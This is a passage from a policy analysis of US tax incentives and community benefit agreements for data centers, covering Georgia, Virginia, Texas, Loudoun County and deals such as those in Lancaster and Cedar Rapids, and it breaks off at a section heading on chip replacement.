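Justice and Shepherd estimate that the exemption cost the state $474.2 million in 2025 and will cost $866.7 million in 2030. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports an official figure of $2.5 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, up from a forecast of $327 million eight months earlier. The $2.5 billion appears to include local taxes and a second exemption, for bulk purchases of computers.

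To judge what Georgia got in return for the exemption, the researchers had to estimate how many data centers would have come without it. In 2022 the same university institute attributed 90% of the data centers to the exemption, a figure it took from a 2019 study for Virginia's legislature. Justice and Shepherd instead attribute 30% to it, using a regression on data from all 50 states that controlled for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. Their estimate uses much better data, but they had to infer each data center's employment from its floor area.

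In the first summary of its report, the state auditor credited the exemption with 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 jobs from operating the data centers. In January the auditor cut these figures to 8,505 and 1,641 without explaining why, the public broadcaster GPB (2026) reported. The new figures are 30% of the old ones, so the first summary had evidently counted every job, including those at data centers that would have come anyway. Even the 1,641 includes jobs at suppliers and at shops where staff spend their wages. Data centers themselves employed an estimated 1,873 people across Georgia, and applying the same 30% share would credit the exemption with about 560 of those jobs.

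The revised summary, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), also puts the exemption's fiscal return at 4%. But the extra state tax it lists, $34.6 million from construction and $6.9 million from operations, is about 9% of the $474.2 million forgone. Nothing in Justice and Shepherd's full report produces 4%. The figure may be a mistake, since 4% is also the state's sales tax rate and appears in the heading of one of the report's tables. The State of Georgia's *Statutory Tax Incentive Evaluations*, which compares the state's business incentives, puts the return at nine cents of new state tax for each dollar of data center exemption and 51 cents for each dollar of the exemption for manufacturers. None of the 22 incentives for which it gives a figure returns a full dollar.

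The 9% treats the whole $474.2 million as lost, but a data center that would have gone elsewhere would have paid Georgia no sales tax. Justice and Shepherd acknowledge this, though they do not adjust the forgone tax for it. With their 30%, the state really lost the tax on the other 70% of purchases, or $332 million, and gained $42 million. The net cost was about $290 million, rather than the $433 million in their tables. The same arithmetic shows how much the result depends on that percentage:

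| Share of data centers attracted by the exemption | Tax lost, $ million | Tax gained, $ million | Net effect on the state, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 474 | 0 | −474 |
| 30% | 332 | 42 | −290 |
| 77% | 107 | 107 | 0 |
| 90% | 47 | 125 | +77 |

The exemption would more than pay for itself at the 90% Georgia assumed in 2022. Counting local property tax would lower the break-even point, because a county collects that tax every year on any data center the exemption brings.

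The summary also reports an "economic" return of 289%, which compares the cost with the value added to Georgia's economy. That value is mostly wages and profits, and little of it reaches the treasury. Justice and Shepherd estimate that collecting the $474.2 million and spending it on schools, health care and other services would have added $625 million in value, about half the $1.26 billion they attribute to the exemption. This comparison also assumes that the state could have collected the full amount.

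### Virginia and Texas

Justice and Shepherd summarise a 2024 study by the Virginia legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission. It found that data centers avoided about $2.7 billion in state sales tax over the ten fiscal years to 2024, more than half of all the state's tax incentives for economic development. The industry supported about 74,000 jobs, mostly in construction. A 2025 report by Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, put the cost to Virginia at $732 million. The auditor's total averages $270 million a year, so the annual cost has probably risen steeply.

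In 2026 Virginia's legislature ended its regular session without a budget, largely because Senate Democrats wanted to end the state's tax exemption for data centers and House Democrats wanted to keep it. Lawmakers eventually kept the exemption and added a tax on the electricity data centers use.

In Texas, the data center tax exemption cost $5.4 million in 2015 and more than $150 million by 2023, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). State forecasters nevertheless predicted in 2023 that it would cost about $130 million in 2025. In 2025 they raised that estimate to more than $1 billion and forecast $3.2 billion for the following two years. At a Senate hearing in July, the state's chief revenue estimator, Brad Reynolds, said the next figure would be "significantly higher". His office expects to approve about ten more data centers a month.

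The Texas Tribune (2026) also reported from the hearing that the state had audited only 20 of the 138 qualifying data centers and found that six had broken their terms. At least four of the six had failed to create the required jobs. To qualify, a company must promise at least 20 well-paid jobs and $200 million of investment. It has five years to deliver but can claim the exemption immediately. Companies that break the terms must repay the tax.

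Texas cities and counties also give data centers property tax abatements. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, counted 53 agreements covering 34 data centers. The agreements guaranteed 465 jobs in total, and about half guaranteed none. The forgone tax comes to more than $2 million per guaranteed job.

Companies may hire more people than they guarantee. Guadalupe County approved an abatement worth an estimated $500 million for a $14.5 billion campus where the developer expects 480 jobs, according to The Real Deal's *CloudBurst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026). Even if all 480 jobs are created, the abatement comes to about $1 million per job. But the county loses that revenue only if the campus would have been built there without the abatement.

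Some politicians and companies now want to end these arrangements. Of the 38 states with data center incentives, 28 considered reducing or ending them in 2026, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Arizona and Ohio have paused new sales tax exemptions. Microsoft said in January that it would no longer seek local tax breaks.

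### Should sales tax fall on business equipment at all?

Walczak objects to calling the exemptions tax breaks. A sales tax is a tax on what households buy. If a state also charges it on what businesses buy to serve those households, the same product is taxed more than once, which economists call pyramiding. Suppose a cloud company buys $1,000 of servers and pays 6% sales tax, or $60. It adds the $60 to the price of the computing it sells to a supermarket chain, which adds it to the price of soap. Shoppers then pay the $60 plus $3.60 in sales tax on it. If the chain adds the $60 to the price of bread instead, shoppers pay a hidden tax on food, which most states exempt from sales tax.

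Pyramiding also affects how businesses operate, because a company can avoid some of the tax by making things itself instead of buying them from a specialist, by keeping slow, power-hungry servers for longer, or by moving to another state. A tax on servers raises costs only for data centers in the state that charges it, whereas customers pay a tax on final sales whether the producer is local or out of state.

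Most states accept this argument for factories. Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 automatically exempt manufacturing machinery. Only New York and West Virginia automatically exempt equipment in every data center, while most other states require a minimum investment or number of jobs. Texas gives up $11.5 billion a year on its manufacturing exemption with little complaint. Walczak sees no reason to tax a server differently from a metal press.

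The theory behind the argument comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government should generally tax final goods and leave inputs alone. Their result assumes that the government can set whatever taxes it likes on final goods and that no economic rent goes untaxed. A state that cannot tax an AI company's rent directly therefore has some reason to tax the company's servers, although the tax would fall equally on a data center that earned no rent.

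Households also pay no sales tax on much of what data centers produce. Some of it is free to them, such as search engines funded by advertising. Walczak loosely estimates that free services make up about 15% of data center output, and argues that states should extend the sales tax to more digital purchases instead of taxing servers. Until a state does so, a household there can subscribe to an AI service without anyone having paid sales tax on the subscription or the chips that run it.

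Walczak models a $1 billion data center that earns $33 million a year to show how heavy the sales tax can be. Without an exemption, it would pay $58.3 million in sales tax in the first year and then an average of $9.7 million a year, or 29% of its annual profit. But $33 million is a return of only 3.3%, and few investors would build a data center for that. At a 10% return, the later payments would take about 10% of profit, which is still substantial.

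Equal tax treatment is also an argument against giving a data center a property tax abatement that a neighboring warehouse does not get.

If a data center would have come anyway, the exemption brings no new investment and leaves the owner with money that would have gone to the state. The owner may keep the money or, under competition, pass it on through lower prices to customers, who mostly live elsewhere. Walczak would still defend the exemption, on the grounds that the state should not have charged the tax in the first place. But the state has to replace the money or spend less, and its residents bear the loss.

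The argument therefore depends heavily on how readily data centers move. California, the only one of the seven leading data center states that taxes the equipment in full, has 11.7% of the group's existing data centers but only 3.7% of those planned. Walczak acknowledges that California has other high costs. Justice and Shepherd note that companies usually consider tax incentives last, after ruling out sites with unsuitable power, infrastructure or disaster risk. A tax break could still decide between two similar sites in neighbouring states, and competition then pushes both states to offer one.

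Griffin and Dunn estimate that if Georgia repealed the exemption, the state would gain $479 million in the 2027 fiscal year and $875 million in 2031 if no data centers left, or $365 million and $613 million if 30% of the activity disappeared. Local governments would gain almost as much. To collect this money, Georgia would also have to stop data centers from using its separate exemption for computer purchases above $15 million. The Georgia Office of Planning and Budget says most of the equipment would qualify for that exemption too.

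### Loudoun County, the best case for a host

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, became a center of the early commercial internet in the 1990s. Companies that needed fast connections built data centers near its fiber lines, and these now occupy about 3% of the county's land. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), an outside group's slide deck that draws on county figures, attributes 45% of local tax revenue and 69% of the year's increase to data centers.

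The size of the county's reserve fund can be used to estimate its data center tax revenue. The board of supervisors set up the fund in 2023 to protect against swings in data center taxes, with a target of 10% of a year's revenue from them. The fund held $80 million, and the 2026 budget proposed adding $47.7 million, which would take it slightly above the target, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. Data centers were therefore paying the county somewhat less than $1.28 billion a year.

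Loudoun County taxes data center equipment at $4.15 per $100 of value and homes at $0.805. Without the data centers, it would have to collect 82% more from everyone else to raise the same amount, though it would probably spend less instead. Spending by county departments has grown about 10% a year since 2023, so residents receive part of the benefit as services and part as lower taxes.

The average homeowner will still pay about $141 more in 2026 because house prices have risen, but the county is cutting its vehicle tax from $3.09 per $100 in 2026 to $2.94 in 2027, Blue Ridge Leader reports.

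The reserve would not last long if companies stopped replacing their servers. Suppose the equipment ranges evenly from new to four years old and loses a fifth of its purchase price each year. If nobody bought replacements, its total value would fall by a third in the first year. The reserve holds only a tenth of a year's data center revenue, so it could not cover the first year's loss if equipment provides more than about 30% of that revenue. Equipment very likely provides more than that, because its tax rate is five times the rate on real estate.

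The county has begun to prepare for the end of the boom by putting more of its data center revenue into one-off projects, which it can postpone if the money falls short. Local taxes will pay for $1.25 billion of its latest six-year building plan, up from $903 million in an earlier one. Loudoun Coalition wants the county to go further by slowing the growth of spending and relying more on homeowners for revenue.

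Other Virginia hosts are collecting smaller amounts. Leesburg, a town within Loudoun, is spending $2.96 million of its data center equipment tax revenue, partly on roads, according to the Town of Leesburg's *Leesburg Town Council Adopts Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. Louisa County has used its data center revenue to cut its personal property tax rate, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*.

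Neighbouring Prince William County has raised its tax rate on computer equipment now that data centers are established there. An increase from $3.70 to $4.15 per $100 was expected to bring in $18 million a year, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). The county then raised the rate to $4.50, according to *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, on the Occoquan District supervisor's page. Raising it much further could lead companies to put new servers elsewhere.

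Few places could repeat Loudoun's success. The county's fiber network and cluster of companies took decades to build, and Virginia's auditor doubts that poorer areas can easily attract data centers. The state also gives up sales tax on the servers that Loudoun taxes, so Virginians elsewhere pay for part of the county's gain.

### Why the cost is often unknown

Tax confidentiality rules can hide the cost of an exemption. In 2022, so few companies used Georgia's exemption that the state could not publish the total without the risk of revealing individual companies' tax information. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2022) instead estimated that the state would forgo about $80 million in revenue on a hypothetical $800 million data center. By 2025, enough companies had used or applied for the exemption that the state could release a total. Even so, Justice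 and Shepherd estimated the cost for some years because companies had not filed their annual reports or could still amend them.

National totals are minimums because they leave out states that release no figures. Good Jobs First found that at least ten states each lose more than $100 million a year in tax revenue, $3.1 billion in all.

Information on local abatements is harder to find because counties and development authorities negotiate each one separately, on different terms. Justice and Shepherd obtained details for only four projects around Atlanta, and they published an average to keep the individual deals private. They could not tell whether the abatements had attracted any of the four. Property tax also depends on how county assessors value a data center, and critics have accused Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, of valuing data centers too low.

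Courier Texas reports that some local officials were asked to approve data centers without adequate information, partly because of developers' nondisclosure agreements. Officials in that position cannot easily find out what a neighbouring county gave up or got in return.

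## What have communities won by negotiating?

Local officials who want more from a data center than ordinary taxes can bargain before construction, while the developer still needs something from them. The result is usually a community benefit agreement, a binding contract in which the developer promises to pay the host community or meet certain conditions. These agreements began with city real estate projects and spread to mines, factories and clean energy. The best-known one for data centers is the agreement that Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated in late 2025 for two AI campuses.

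### How an agreement works

Either a local government or a coalition of residents, unions and local organisations can sign an agreement with the developer. The World Resources Institute reports in *Powering Progress* that coalitions have signed few agreements for data centers so far. A city usually has more to trade because it can offer to rezone land, connect the site to its water pipes, cut taxes or keep its rules unchanged for some years, while a coalition can offer only its support or an end to its opposition. Either side can sue the other for breaking a signed agreement.

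A zoning rule applies to every data center in the area, while a community benefit agreement is a contract that covers one project. The contract can include things that no zoning code could demand, such as money for a fire station. But it gives the public fewer chances to comment, because a council passes a zoning rule after public hearings, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. Local officials who spoke to the Federation, a policy research group, thought a community needs both, because a contract cannot fill a gap in the zoning code. Some states limit what a city can ask for. Texas bars local governments from requiring these agreements, and Tennessee does not let them make one a condition of state incentives or tax breaks.

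Developers often set up a separate company for each data center, and if that company goes bankrupt or sells the site, the community may have nobody to collect from. One protection is a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the city a fixed sum if the developer misses a payment. The city collects by presenting the documents listed in the letter. It does not have to win a lawsuit first, and payment does not depend on the developer's finances. The November 2025 draft of the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) requires the other party, three limited liability companies, to provide a $20 million letter of credit or, if the city accepts it, a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million.

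### Ten agreements compared

The Federation of American Scientists looked for other deals in news reports, then got some of the contracts through public records requests. Most have titles such as "development agreement", and only Lancaster's is explicitly a community benefit agreement. The Federation's *Before Breaking Ground*, published in September 2026, compares ten deals and describes them all as executed, meaning signed, but Frederick County, Maryland, had only a draft, and St. Louis may still have been negotiating parts of its text.

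Eight of the ten include payments or payment figures, and nine have tax terms. Only five cover noise, and only two cover the disposal of old equipment. The table shows the payments and the tax relief for seven of the places.

| Host community | Payments promised | Local tax relief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | none |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | up to $18 million | 70% property tax rebate for 20 years, about $529 million |
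| Festus, Missouri | $45 million | equipment tax cut by 100%, then 95%, then 75%, over 25 years |
| Warrenton, Missouri | $79 million | equipment tax cut by 75% for 15 to 20 years |
| St. Louis, Missouri | almost $16 million | none |
| El Paso, Texas | none | 80% city property tax rebate, up to $550 million including county relief |
| Frederick County, Maryland (rejected draft) | $110 million | none |

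In Lancaster and St. Louis, the payments come on top of full local taxes, which can be worth far more than anything the city negotiated. St. Louis expects $432 million in local tax from its data center over ten years, 27 times the payment.

The same was true of Frederick County's draft. County Executive Jessica Fitzwater announced the $110 million package on September 1, 2026. It included $40 million for a community center, $30 million for an elementary school and $1 million for a fire engine. The developer, Catellus, expected the finished campus to bring the county $215 million a year in taxes and fees, according to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026). If that forecast was right, the package equalled about six months of that revenue. In return, the county would have frozen the site's zoning for eight years, with a possible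 five-year extension. Fitzwater rejected the developer's application within two weeks (Frederick Pulse, *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement*, 2026; Gibson, *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer*, 2026).

Another of Frederick's draft terms might eventually have been worth more than the $110 million. Frederick County's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* (2026) lists a promise by Catellus to publicly support a new state law, which the county needs before it can tax the equipment inside data centers. Loudoun County, just across the Potomac River, gets much of its data center revenue from that kind of tax. But Catellus's support would not guarantee that the legislature would pass the law.

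In Festus the developer pays the $45 million only if it gets the tax relief. Over 25 years the reductions add up to 22 full years of equipment tax, so the payment covers the loss only if the tax would have been less than about $2 million a year. At Georgia's rates, the tax on equipment in the representative Atlanta complex described earlier would be about $16 million a year, even after the first set had aged. Unless the Festus project is very small, or would not have come without the relief, the town is giving up more than it receives.

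An agreement can also change who gets the money. In Warrenton, the developer promises $45 million to the county sheriff, $30 million to the emergency services board and $100,000 to the school district. Schools often depend heavily on property tax, and in St. Louis they expect nearly half of the data center's local taxes. Warrenton's schools will still collect tax on the land and buildings, but they will get only a quarter of the usual equipment tax, through a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), an agreed sum that replaces a tax.

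The Federation also points out that Warrenton will issue $85 billion in bonds, about $10 million per resident. The city takes legal ownership of the equipment and leases it back to the company, which exempts the equipment from property tax. Under this kind of arrangement, the company's lease payments normally back the bonds and the city owes nothing.

Some communities got less. In Pima County, Arizona, the company can decide whether to pay the sums in its agreement. Marysville, Ohio, exempts new buildings from property tax for 15 years and expects a payment in lieu of taxes of about $1.2 million a year from a project costing around $1 billion.

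### Cedar Rapids in full

Cedar Rapids approved its agreement with QTS, a data center operator, in January 2025. QTS must invest at least $750 million, build in at least two phases and create at least 15 permanent jobs in each. Baranowski (2025) reports in *Cedar Rapids City Council approves data center agreement* that the city estimated the project would generate $1 billion in property tax over 20 years. The city will return to QTS 70% of the tax on the added value, or about $529 million, and most of a fee on the campus's electricity. QTS pays $300,000 a year for each phase, for up to 20 years, into a "community betterment fund" capped at $18 million.

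Cedar Rapids amended the agreement in December 2025 to allow up to seven phases. The expected tax and the rebate roughly doubled, but the cap on the fund stayed the same, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Scope of QTS data project in Cedar Rapids continuing to grow*.

| $ million | January 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected property tax | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Rebate to QTS | −529 | up to −1,000 |
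| Community fund | +18 | +18 |
| Left for the public | 489 | 1,018 |
| Fund as a share of the rebate | 3.4% | 1.8% |

Even the 3.4% is a little high. The January tax estimates cover only the first two phases, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Cedar Rapids council approves development agreement for QTS data center project*, and two phases would pay only $12 million into the fund. Payments reach the cap with the third phase, so the fourth to seventh phases add nothing. Without the cap, seven phases would pay $42 million.

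The tax estimates may also be too high. A billion dollars over 20 years is $50 million a year, almost 7% of the $750 million that QTS has promised to invest. Property taxes are rarely that high, so the city is presumably counting on a much larger project than the contract guarantees. QTS has spoken of eventually investing $10 billion.

The deal's value to the city depends mostly on what QTS would have done without it. If QTS would have built in Cedar Rapids anyway, the city gave up $511 million of the $1 billion it would have received. If QTS would have gone elsewhere, the city gained $489 million, less the cost of roads, police and other services. Mayor Tiffany O'Donnell defended the rebate on the second assumption: "If Cedar Rapids doesn't compete, we lose."

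The Cedar Rapids council could not know whether QTS would have come without a rebate, but it could have estimated the chance. On the city's figures, the deal leaves the city better off on average only if that chance was below 49%. Georgia's researchers estimated that 70% of the state's data centers would have come without its sales tax exemption. At that rate, Cedar Rapids would have done better to refuse. But a company choosing between similar cities may care more about a local rebate than the Georgia figure suggests, and the QTS rebate was worth far more than the average abatement around Atlanta.

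A smaller rebate from Cedar Rapids might also have been enough for QTS, but nobody outside the company knows how much smaller. Louisiana's negotiators with Meta treated finding that minimum as their whole task, according to Lake (2026), in *Meta's AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion*. Mike Busada, a lawyer who worked on those deals, said, "We don't want to give them a dollar more than we have to."

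O'Donnell also expects at least $100 million a year in property tax once the rebates end. By then the first buildings will be 20 years old, so the city will collect the full tax only if QTS keeps reinvesting in the site.

### Gifts and household payments

Developers also offer money outside long contracts. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million to renovate a recreation center in Saline, Michigan, with a waterfall and a lazy river (Hoplamazian, *Want an Animal Shelter?*, 2026). The gift equals about 23 cents per $1,000 of the cost of the $43 billion data center nearby. Compass Datacenters paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. Lancaster's $20 million is about $3.30 per $1,000 of the $6 billion that the cloud company CoreWeave has committed there, according to Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026).

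The $50,000 bonuses that teachers received in Richland Parish, Louisiana, came from sales tax, although Hoplamazian describes them as coming from Meta. Meta is exempt from most sales tax on the equipment for its data center there, but it still pays a 1% local sales tax, and a local ordinance directs that money to bonuses for school employees, Lake reports. Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that recruits businesses, also links the bonuses to higher sales tax collections. The parish collected $42.9 million in sales and use tax in nine months, more than double the previous year's total, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in the Pelican Institute's *For the Children?*. Collections will probably fall when construction ends.

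Meta's own gifts to the parish have been much smaller, totaling a little over $1 million in a year and a half, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. That is about two cents per $1,000 of the project's cost. A 1% tax has done far more for the schools than Meta's gifts, even though the state had exempted the company from the rest of the tax.

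In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, NorthPoint Development has proposed giving every household $10,000 if it can build a large data center for Amazon. Some residents call this a bribe. The money depends on the township's approval, and officials are supposed to judge a project by its effect on everyone, including people outside the township who would get nothing. Poorer households would also find the offer hardest to refuse. The offer is cheap for the developer, since each thousand households would cost $10 million, or 0.1% of a $10 billion campus.

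Others see such payments as fair compensation. Developers pay farmers for land without being accused of bribery, and neighbors also give something up when they accept noise, traffic and a changed view. Cash also lets residents choose how to spend it. At 5% interest, $10,000 is worth about $800 a year for 20 years, which is more than construction is likely to add to a typical tenant's rent.

Paying every household the same amount is the weaker part of the offer because people living next to the data center bear more of the burden than people five miles away. Festus addresses this more directly by letting owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet of its data center sell them under a buyout program.

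### Can a community enforce what it won?

In October 2026, a developer was offering a community benefits agreement in McLean County, Illinois. Some people there saw it as a tool for building trust, and others saw it as empty promises (Howell 2026, *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean*). There is some evidence for each view in Lancaster's draft contract.

Lancaster's money is fairly safe once it falls due, but nearly all of it depends on construction going ahead. The developer pays $2.5 million into each of two funds when it gets the construction loan for the first building, and the same again when the building opens. A second building on the same campus triggers an equal set of payments, bringing the total to $20 million. The developer owes none of that total for the other campus, where it plans its largest building. If it never gets its permits and loans,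 the city receives only $250,000 for planning.

The promises about conduct vary more in strictness. Each campus may use no more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day, a limit the city can check against a meter. The previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000 gallons, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. The promise of 100% clean energy is looser. The developer can keep it by buying certificates for clean power generated anywhere in the United States, and a ten-year supply contract counts as full compliance for the 20-year term. The developer can also pay between $2.5 million and $10 million to lower the target to 80% or 60%.

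Lancaster's contract also left the developer's plans for noise control, emergencies, waste equipment and local hiring to be submitted after signing. The hiring plan will contain percentage goals, but the contract requires only "good faith efforts" to meet them. In *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*, the Federation of American Scientists blames the timing of the negotiations. By the time the city negotiated, its zoning officer had advised that existing rules allowed the data centers, and demolition had begun. The city was preparing stricter zoning rules, but the contract exempts the project from them, with a two-year deadline for the second campus to submit its plans.

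If the developer breaks a promise about its conduct, the city must give it 30 to 60 days to fix the problem, and can then ask a court to order compliance or stop operations. Residents cannot sue under the contract. They can complain to the city about noise, but the city may demand a new noise test only once every two years. Enforcement therefore depends on whether future mayors are willing to take a large taxpayer to court.

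Automatic penalties depend less on political will. If St. Louis collects less tax than its agreement projects, the developer must pay $15,000 for every $100,000 of the shortfall. If the data center brought in half of the expected $432 million, the developer would owe about $32 million and the city would still be about $184 million short. In El Paso, the city can reduce Meta's rebate if jobs fall below 50, and in Warrenton, the developer owes extra PILOTs if it misses its job targets. These two clauses contradict the Federation's statement that none of the ten agreements has binding employment requirements, though they cover few jobs.

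Ending a bad agreement is difficult. In 2026, some El Paso council members tried to cancel the city's deal with Meta, but the council voted against doing so, according to the *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* from New Jersey's economic development agency (NJEDA). If Frederick County had signed its draft agreement and then broken it, the county might have had to return the money and pay penalties.

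Nondisclosure agreements are common outside Texas too. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with data centers have signed them, the World Resources Institute reports. DeKalb, Illinois, must let the developer review public records requests and black out material before the city releases it. Lancaster Stands Up, a local group, says the city kept residents out of the negotiations and revealed the details only at the last minute. A Michigan township has banned blanket nondisclosure agreements, and legislators in ten states have proposed banning nondisclosure agreements for public employees.

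Nobody has tested the closure clauses. Several people the Federation interviewed knew of no data center that had shut down permanently. Marysville has the strongest protection. If the data center stops operating for more than a year, the city can recover up to three years of forgone taxes, secured by a legal claim on the property. In Lancaster, the two sides would negotiate an early end to the contract, which would probably release the developer from promises rather than add any. Brookings suggests exit fees for data centers that close early. A letter of credit could also secure those fees if it stayed in force for the life of the building.

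### Mining agreements and wind-farm funds

Mining companies in Canada have signed impact and benefit agreements with Indigenous communities for decades. A company typically promises jobs, training, contracts for local firms and payments, and the community often agrees not to oppose the mine. Some of these communities have far more bargaining power than an American county does. In Nunavut, for example, a large mine normally cannot go ahead until the company has an agreement with the Inuit.

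Some of these agreements also pay the community more when the project does well. At the Raglan nickel mine in northern Quebec, Inuit organisations negotiated 4.5% of operating cash flow in 1995, payable after the company had recovered its initial investment. The data center payments in the table are fixed sums or a charge per square foot, so they won't rise if AI turns out to be very profitable. Brookings describes a proposal for data centers to contribute at least 0.5% of gross revenue. At that minimum, the example one-gigawatt campus, which needs $11.4 billion a year in revenue to break even, would pay $57 million a year, compared with $300,000 for each phase in Cedar Rapids.

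Results differ widely between communities. For *Negotiations in the Indigenous World* (2016), Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh studied 45 negotiations between Aboriginal groups and mining companies in Australia, along with detailed cases there and in Canada. Some groups won large payments and real control over environmental damage, while others got very little. Political organisation and access to expert help explained much of the difference. Ken Caine and Naomi Krogman warned in *Powerful or Just Plain Power-Full?* (2010) that confidentiality and promises not to object can stop Canadian communities from learning from each other or raising problems later. Confidentiality also makes it hard for researchers to measure how the agreements have affected local incomes.

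Wind farm payments are more standardized. In Britain, new onshore wind farms are recommended to pay £5,000 a year per megawatt of capacity into a fund for nearby communities. If a megawatt costs about £1.5 million to build, the payment is 0.33% of the cost each year. Cedar Rapids gets 0.12% on a phase costing $250 million. A standard rate saves each village from bargaining alone, but it has not ended the argument about motives. In *Good Neighbours, Public Relations and Bribes* (2010), Noel Cass, Gordon Walker and Patrick Devine-Wright found people divided over whether such funds were neighborly or corrupt.

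Communities that own their turbines receive much more. Aquatera, a consultancy, estimated in 2021 that community-owned wind farms in Scotland paid their communities about £170,000 a year per megawatt, 34 times the standard payment. Point and Sandwick Trust, which owns such a wind farm, commissioned the estimate. The comparison also overstates the benefit of ownership, because the owners borrowed money and bore the risk of breakdowns and low prices. Some of what they earned was a normal return on their investment, and some came from subsidies that new projects can no longer get.

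Ownership may affect opinion as well. Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen compared residents of Gigha, a Scottish island whose community owns its turbines, with people living near commercial wind farms on the neighbouring mainland. The islanders were more positive about wind power, but most people in both places supported it.

A village can borrow enough to buy a few turbines, but buying 1% of a $40 billion AI campus would cost $400 million, mostly for chips that would soon need replacing.

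## What decides how large a share a host community gets?

Lancaster gave up no local tax when it signed with its data center developer, while Cedar Rapids agreed to return about half of the property tax it expected. How much a host keeps depends largely on where else the developer could build and whether the company could still leave after construction.

### Two counties and one developer

Suppose a developer will build one data center in either of two counties, and the sites suit it equally well. Each county would gain 100 from hosting at ordinary tax rates, after paying for roads, police and other services. County A offers a tax break of 10, and County B offers 20. A county that wins with a break of 90 still gains 10, so the bidding continues until the break is close to 100. The developer ends up with nearly all the gain, and the winning county is hardly better off than the loser.

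If both counties agree not to bid, the developer picks one, and that county keeps the full 100. Each can expect 50 on average. But a county that quietly offers a break of 1 gets the project for certain and keeps 99, so the agreement needs someone to enforce it.

A county with a scarce site can keep part of the gain from hosting even without any agreement. Suppose hosting is worth 100 to each of two counties, and County A has spare grid capacity that is worth 60 to the developer because it avoids a long wait. County B can offer a tax break of at most 100, so County A wins with a break of just over 40 and keeps nearly 60. Even without the grid advantage, County A keeps something if its rival has less to gain. If County B would gain only 70 from hosting, it stops bidding at 70, and County A keeps nearly 30.

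The developer may also be bluffing about a rival site. Companies often negotiate through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. Bahar and Wright list Vadata, Inc. for Amazon, and Design LLC and Sharka LLC for Google. A county that doesn't know the parent company cannot easily check what that company accepted elsewhere, or whether it is really considering another site.

*Bidding for Firms* (Slattery 2025) models this contest as an English auction, in which bids rise until one bidder remains. It uses data on about 400 large subsidy deals across all industries from 2002 to 2017. The average company promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years, or about $107,000 a job, compared with more than $2 million per guaranteed job for the Texas abatements described earlier. States spent over $40 billion on the subsidies, but their gains from winning companies were only about $13 billion higher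 than they would have been without subsidies, according to a Microeconomic Insights summary also titled *Bidding for Firms*.

Economists who defend the bidding point out that it can send a project to the place that needs it most. If a county with high unemployment would gain 100 from a factory and a prosperous one would gain 40, a subsidy lets the poorer county outbid the richer. Slattery finds that this effect is small, with competition raising the combined gains of companies and states by about 4%, or 1.2% after allowing for the consultants that companies hire to run the process. Governors facing re-election also pay more for a manufacturing plant, so a high bid may be a poor guide to what residents would gain.

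Counties within one state compete too. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's auditor, calculated the local tax on $150 million of computer equipment over five years. The tax ranged from $10.8 million in one county to $0.4 million in another, because some counties have cut their rates sharply to attract data centers. Loudoun has not needed to, since it can offer its fiber network and cluster of companies. New Albany, Ohio, also had an advantage, having laid fiber-optic cable in its business park before Amazon arrived. The city collects a special assessment on property values there, which brought in $10 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*.

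### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how foreign mining and oil companies lose bargaining power after they invest, a pattern he called the "obsolescing bargain". Before anyone knows whether a deposit will be profitable, a government with little capital or expertise has to offer generous terms. Once the mine is working, the company has spent its money and cannot move the mine. By then the government has learned how the business runs, and voters see the profits but have forgotten the risk, so the government demands a larger share. Chile, for example, raised taxes on American-owned copper mines over several decades and nationalised them in 1971.

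Virginia has gone through a milder version. It introduced its sales tax exemption statewide in 2010, when it wanted data centers. By fiscal 2025 the exemption was costing $1.6 billion a year, about 16 times early projections, according to Bloomberg Tax. When the state Senate tried to end it ahead of schedule, the dispute was partly about Virginia's reputation for keeping its word to business, Khalil (2026) reports in *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse*. The Virginia Chamber of Commerce (2026) warned legislators that repeal would send "an exceptionally negative message" to companies in every industry.

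Repeal would have affected existing data centers, because the exemption applies every time an owner replaces equipment (The Commonwealth Institute, *Making Data Centers Pay Their Fair Share Funds Affordability*, 2026). *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that the June settlement kept the exemption and capped the new tax on data centers' electricity. Existing data centers cannot move to avoid that tax, but companies will take it into account when planning new ones.

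### How replacing the chips restores the power to leave

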